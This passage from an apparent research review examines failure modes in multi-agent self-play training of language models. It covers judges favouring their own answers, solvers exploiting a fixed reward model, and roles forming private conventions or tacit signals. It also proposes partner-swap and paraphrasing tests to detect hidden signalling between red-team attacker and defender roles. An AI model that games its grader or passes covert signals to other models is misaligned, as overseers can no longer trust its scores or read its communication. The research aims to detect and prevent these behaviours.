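The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve doesn't have this incentive, because it gets no reward for giving a high grade. It would have the incentive if the training code credited the judge's text with the solver's reward. Africa and Ting used one model in one role, so their result shows a danger of self-grading but doesn't test whether separate roles learn to help each other.

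### A standing preference for the model's own answers

A judge may also favour its own style before self-play begins. This is hard to measure, because a model that chooses its own answer may be right, or it may be guessing on a question it can't solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations using cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. They compare how often the judge still votes for its own answer with how often it votes for another model's answer that also loses to the competitor. They count only the extra votes for its own answer as self-preference.

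The table shows their results for the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, where three other models decided which answer was better.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

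The smallest models were close to guessing and showed no preference for their own answers. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes came from self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments and attribute an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in them to the judge's uncertainty. Their abstract describes that percentage differently, so the results for individual models are safer to rely on. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) addresses the same problem by comparing answers of equal quality.

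Multi-Agent Evolve trains the 3B model in the table, so that model probably started with little preference for its own answers. However, Roytburg and colleagues tested choices between two answers, while Multi-Agent Evolve scores answers one at a time against a rubric. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Pombal and colleagues found that judges grading with rubrics favoured models from their own family.

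Self-preference also matters less in these systems than in a contest between models. One model writes all the answers, so subtracting the baseline cancels any bonus the judge gives them all equally. But when some answers match the judge's usual style better than others, training reinforces that style, whether or not those answers are better.

### Outputs that exploit a fixed judge

The Python answers in Language Self-Play have a different cause. The solver found a kind of answer that the reward model overrated. The reward model's weights didn't change, and it belonged to a different model family from the solver. This was not collusion either, because the game was zero-sum. A solver with separate weights could have found the same shortcut.

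Kuba and colleagues saw a related problem with every training method they tried. Scores from that reward model rose, but results on AlpacaEval did not. They switched to Skywork-Reward-V2 for the published comparisons and found it much more reliable. The switch could have prevented some of the degeneration even without the quality score.

Grading a saved set of answers throughout training would help distinguish these causes. If the judge's grades for the saved answers rise, its standards have changed. If those grades stay the same while its grades for new answers rise, and an outside judge's grades show no improvement, the solver is probably exploiting the judge.

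Freezing the judge keeps its standards from changing but may limit how far the solver can improve. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen judge with one that trains alongside a challenger and solver. The average benchmark score was 34.5 with the frozen judge and 37.6 with the trained one. The judge is a reward model with separate weights, and it learns from pairs of answers without using its own scores as labels. Each pair ranks either the solver's answer above the challenger's or an answer assembled from solved subtasks above a direct answer.

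These labels aren't always right. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, although this later rose to 70–80%. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. Always labelling the solver's answer as better could teach the judge to recognise the solver's style instead of quality, which would create a new self-preference. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that the judge learned something more useful, but they don't rule out this problem. Chu and colleagues leave using a single model in all three roles to future work.

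### Rewarding accurate self-assessment in DeepSeekMath-V2

A model that grades its own work need not be lenient if training rewards accurate grades. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, apply this idea to mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They first train a verifier on proofs that human experts have scored as 0 for fundamentally flawed, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 1 for complete. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is v, the verifier earns

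1 − |v − s|

A verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore use experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. This raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the scores. Part of that improvement could therefore come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier.

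The proof generator starts as a copy of the verifier. Before Shao and colleagues trained it to assess itself, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They then required it to write a proof and grade it, and rewarded it with

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the generator's grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verification score for its analysis is also high. If a proof is fundamentally flawed, the generator earns 0 for claiming it is perfect and 0.24 for admitting the flaws with full accuracy. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator gains much more from fixing its mistakes than from only admitting them.

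With extensive search and checking at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, and on problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real errors in its proofs. Sharing weights therefore does not by itself prevent strict grading. However, Shao and colleagues don't compare training with and without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's contribution is unclear.

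The verifier can still miss errors. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert labels, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no genuine problem. A flaw that the verifier always missed would therefore produce a wrong label, much as a shared mistake does under majority voting. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also graded the competition proofs, so errors the verifier missed can't have inflated those scores.

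## Tacit signalling: private conventions in Hanabi, negotiation and Adversarial Taboo

A tacit signal is a feature of one role's output that carries no task content but changes the other role's action in a way that benefits both. For example, a proposer might add a certain phrase whenever the answer is 7. Such signals are harder to spot than easy tasks or generous grades because transcripts containing them can look normal.

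### When the rewards support a signal

Suppose one role, the sender, sees a coin and the other, the guesser, has to guess which side is up. The guesser's reward is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the sender's reward is the opposite. If the guesser is right with probability q, its average reward is 2q − 1 and the sender's is 1 − 2q. If a quirk in the sender's wording let the guesser be right 90% of the time, the guesser would average 0.8 and the sender −0.8, so training the sender tends to remove the quirk.

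Now suppose both roles also get a bonus c for a correct guess. The sender's average reward becomes

1 − 2q + cq = 1 − (2 − c)q

This rises with q only if c is above 2, so the bonus has to outweigh what the sender loses. The threshold disappears if the shared reward depends on something that doesn't affect the opposed rewards, such as reaching an agreement of any kind. Helping the partner then doesn't lower the sender's opposed reward, and even a small bonus can sustain a signal.

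Self-RedTeam has no reward of this kind. Its format and intent rewards depend only on each role's own text, so a signal to the partner can't raise them. The quality score in Language Self-Play is a better candidate for such a reward, because both roles share it.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

The clearest examples come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand, to help build five stacks in order for a maximum of 25 points. All the players share one score, so nothing discourages signals. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

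In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much agents rely on such conventions. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired each agent with itself and with the other agents trained by the same method. The first row of the table uses the Simplified Action Decoder, which was the best learning method for Hanabi at the time. In the extra task, the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

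| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the collapse to 2.52. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card".

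The cross-play partners differed in network design as well as in random seed (the starting point for a run's random choices), which made the test harder. An existing self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked that agent because it did well in cross-play. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much the partners differ.

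Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from giving colours arbitrary meanings. In each training game, every agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be another's red. A hint still points to the right cards, but "blue means play the leftmost card" no longer works, because the partner may see a different colour. Formally, other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

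where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with itself, but two agents trained separately this way match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. An agent trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, the only one that both players can identify without a prior agreement.

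Other-play also helped when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

Other-play can leave private conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which survives relabelling because it treats all colours alike. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains each agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. In three-player Hanabi, its first-level agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for other-play. Giving up conventions lowered scores by about 3.5 points with familiar partners and raised them by about 3 with unfamiliar ones.

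### Whether language models already share a code

A model that plays both roles might not need to learn a code if it already interprets a cue the way it would use it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by prompting models without training them. In their main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb for free, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.

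If both players know what the light means, they earn 10. If they have no agreement and Bob guesses right only half the time, they average 0, so settling for a guaranteed 5 is better. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat and coordinated well with itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, however, Bob decided that "on" naturally meant a dog.

Other models lacked a stable code even when playing with themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal. Renaming the signals or translating the game into German also changed how several models played. Sharing weights therefore doesn't guarantee a shared code, although Gemini's success shows that a model can have one without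 any training in the game.

Training can create conventions where prompting doesn't. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that ordinary models did not develop efficient shorthand over repeated rounds of a description game, but specially trained ones did. These conventions need not be private, so shorter messages are weak evidence of a secret code. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), speaker models learned from simulated games between models, then played with people. Over the course of a game with photographs, their messages became 41% shorter and communication succeeded 16% more often.

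### Negotiation under three kinds of reward

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied how closely the two players' interests aligned while keeping the game the same. The players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently. After discussing the division, each player submits a private proposal listing the items it wants. If the proposals don't add up to exactly the items available, both players get nothing.

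If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of its partner's, the player's reward is

X + λY

The game is cooperative at λ = 1, mixed at λ = 0 and strictly competitive at λ = −1. In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played both sides of 500 games with the same weights, then trained on the dialogues that scored above average.

The table shows the scores before training and at their best, and the agreement rates before training and after ten rounds.

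| Setting | Self-play score | Score with humans | Self-play agreement | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

The cooperative reward encourages private conventions the most, yet the model also improved greatly with human partners, so most of what it learned was useful with anyone. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the model following the rules and no longer inventing items. They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for it to overfit to itself.

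Some of the improvement in self-play didn't carry over to human partners. In the cooperative setting, scores with humans began to fall before the tenth round, and by the end the model agreed with itself 27 points more often than with people. The gap could come from a private convention, but the dialogues had also become much longer, and people sometimes didn't read long messages in full. Testing the model with a partner from another training run would help separate the two explanations, because that partner would process the whole message but wouldn't know the convention.

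In the strictly competitive setting, the model learned a private convention of submitting the items that its opponent should receive instead of its own. When both sides did this, their proposals were still compatible, so agreement rose in self-play. But a human who followed the instructions would list the same items as the model, so the proposals would conflict. In preliminary tests, the model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games with people, and it didn't improve against GPT-4 either.

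The training wasn't really zero-sum, so this result isn't the counterexample it appears to be to the claim that zero-sum rewards discourage coordination. Few games had positive scores, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that scored zero as long as they ended in agreement. They trained on both players' dialogues from those games, which amounts to a shared reward for agreeing. They think the strange strategy took hold because there were so few successful games that a few odd ones had a large influence.

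Shared weights probably helped it spread. Suppose each player inverts its proposal with probability p. Leaving aside equal splits, the proposals match if both players invert or neither does, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Once p is above one half, each player does better by inverting more often. In a simple policy-gradient version, gradient coupling initially makes p rise twice as fast as it would in two separate networks that started as identical copies. The separate networks could still learn the convention, but more slowly. Inverted proposals aren't quite a tacit signal, since the players submit them privately and neither responds to the other's proposal.

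### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, a word game by Cheng and colleagues, only the attacker knows the target word. The attacker wins if the defender says the word without realising it or guesses wrong. The defender has one guess and wins if it is right. If neither player wins within five turns, the game is a tie. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so an attacker that secretly revealed the word would help the defender and lower its own score.

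Cheng and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B to imitate GPT-4's games. Each of the three self-play rounds then had the same steps:

1. They made a frozen copy of the current model.
2. The copy played both roles, with target words from a list of 50,000.
3. They trained the current model on the attacker's messages from games the attacker won, and on the defender's messages from games the defender won.

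Training excluded the losing side's messages because negative advantages made it unstable. This weakens the pressure against leaks. An attacker's message that gives the word away usually loses the game, so training neither reinforces nor directly penalises it. The defender's correct guess is included in training, so the defender can learn to read accidental leaks. The attacker still has no incentive to produce them, and with only three rounds of training, the two roles had few chances to adapt to each other.

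During self-play, the dialogues shortened to fewer turns and fewer words per message. This could suggest a private code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that their reward design encourages shorter games. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether the players are using a code. In one published game from the third round, the word was "ray", and the attacker asked almost the same vague question about sunlight three times before the defender guessed "rays". Earlier messages had mentioned the sun's energy and a radiant beam, so ordinary inference could explain the guess.

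The experiments did not test for private cues. The models' win rates against GPT-4 rose with each round, which shows that some of their skill worked against another opponent. But GPT-4 had supplied the games they first imitated, so it may have shared some of their habits. Cheng and colleagues also matched attackers against defenders from different rounds, but all came from the same training process. To prevent overfitting, the researchers reworded the role prompts in eight ways, but they did not reword the messages between the players. They write that it remains unclear whether the models learned to cheat or bluff.

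*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the game, with a dataset of 32,000 Taboo dialogues, including 9,000 in which GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 played against themselves. The defender again earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, so a leak that helped the defender would still hurt the attacker.

### A test for shared weights

None of the attacker-defender studies discussed so far directly demonstrates tacit signalling between roles that share weights. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the studies didn't include the tests most likely to reveal it. Reading a sample of transcripts wouldn't settle the question, because language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text.

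A better test would swap partners between several independent training runs. Suppose the defenders from two runs resist 92% and 86% of the attacks from their own partners, but 85% and 81% after the swap. The average falls 6 points, from 89% to 83%. Every attacker and defender appears once in each average, so differences in general strength roughly cancel. The tournament between ABS and Self-RedTeam doesn't measure this gap because it didn't test the defenders against their own attackers.

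The researchers would then repeat the test with separate weights for each role, using the same data, rewards and number of updates. Separate models can also adapt to each other, so a 5-point gap in this second test would mean sharing weights added only about 1 point.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that cross-play scores tend to fall into clusters, so a few runs can easily miss some of them. They advise using each run in only one swapped pair, to keep the results independent, and removing runs that play badly even with themselves, so that incompetence isn't mistaken for a clash of conventions.

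Wolski and colleagues also tested whether partners need different training code or just different seeds. They used other-play to train agents for the cooperative game Yokai, using 11 versions of the code that produced competent players. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 across versions, so different seeds were enough in this case. That may not hold for ordinary self-play, since other-play is designed to remove arbitrary conventions.

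With language models, two runs may also inherit the same convention from their base model. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, different models writing strategies as code independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, because they paired the letters and numbers in order. Swapping partners wouldn't reveal such a convention, so the test should also include partners from another model family. *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes that an adaptive agent may follow different conventions with different partners. Such an agent might pick up a stranger's convention during a long conversation, which would hide the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners.

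The next step is to have an outside model paraphrase every message before the partner reads it. Like other-play's relabelling, this keeps the meaning but changes the details that might carry a signal. Self-RedTeam hides the reasoning, so paraphrasing the messages would cover the whole channel. Paraphrasing may also weaken the attacks, so the test is whether it shrinks the gap between original and swapped partners. A signal in the choice of topic would survive paraphrasing, just as "any colour means play your fifth card" survived other-play.

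### Signalling or overfitting

A defender could fail both tests without any signalling. If its attacker opens most harmful requests with a fictional story, the defender may learn to refuse anything that starts that way. It would then do worse against other attackers and when requests are paraphrased. The defender has overfitted to the attacker's style, but the attacker isn't signalling, because it gains nothing from being recognisable.

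Researchers could tell the two apart by removing the suspected cue and measuring both roles' rewards. If the defender does worse and the attacker does better, the cue was a weakness the defender had learned to exploit. If both do worse, the cue was helping both, as a tacit signal would.

Another check is to train the attacker further against a frozen defender. An attacker whose style gives it away should drop the habit, because doing so raises its reward. If it keeps using the cue even after trying alternatives, the rewards probably support a signal. The attacker needs a separate copy of the weights or its own adapter, so that training it doesn't change the defender.
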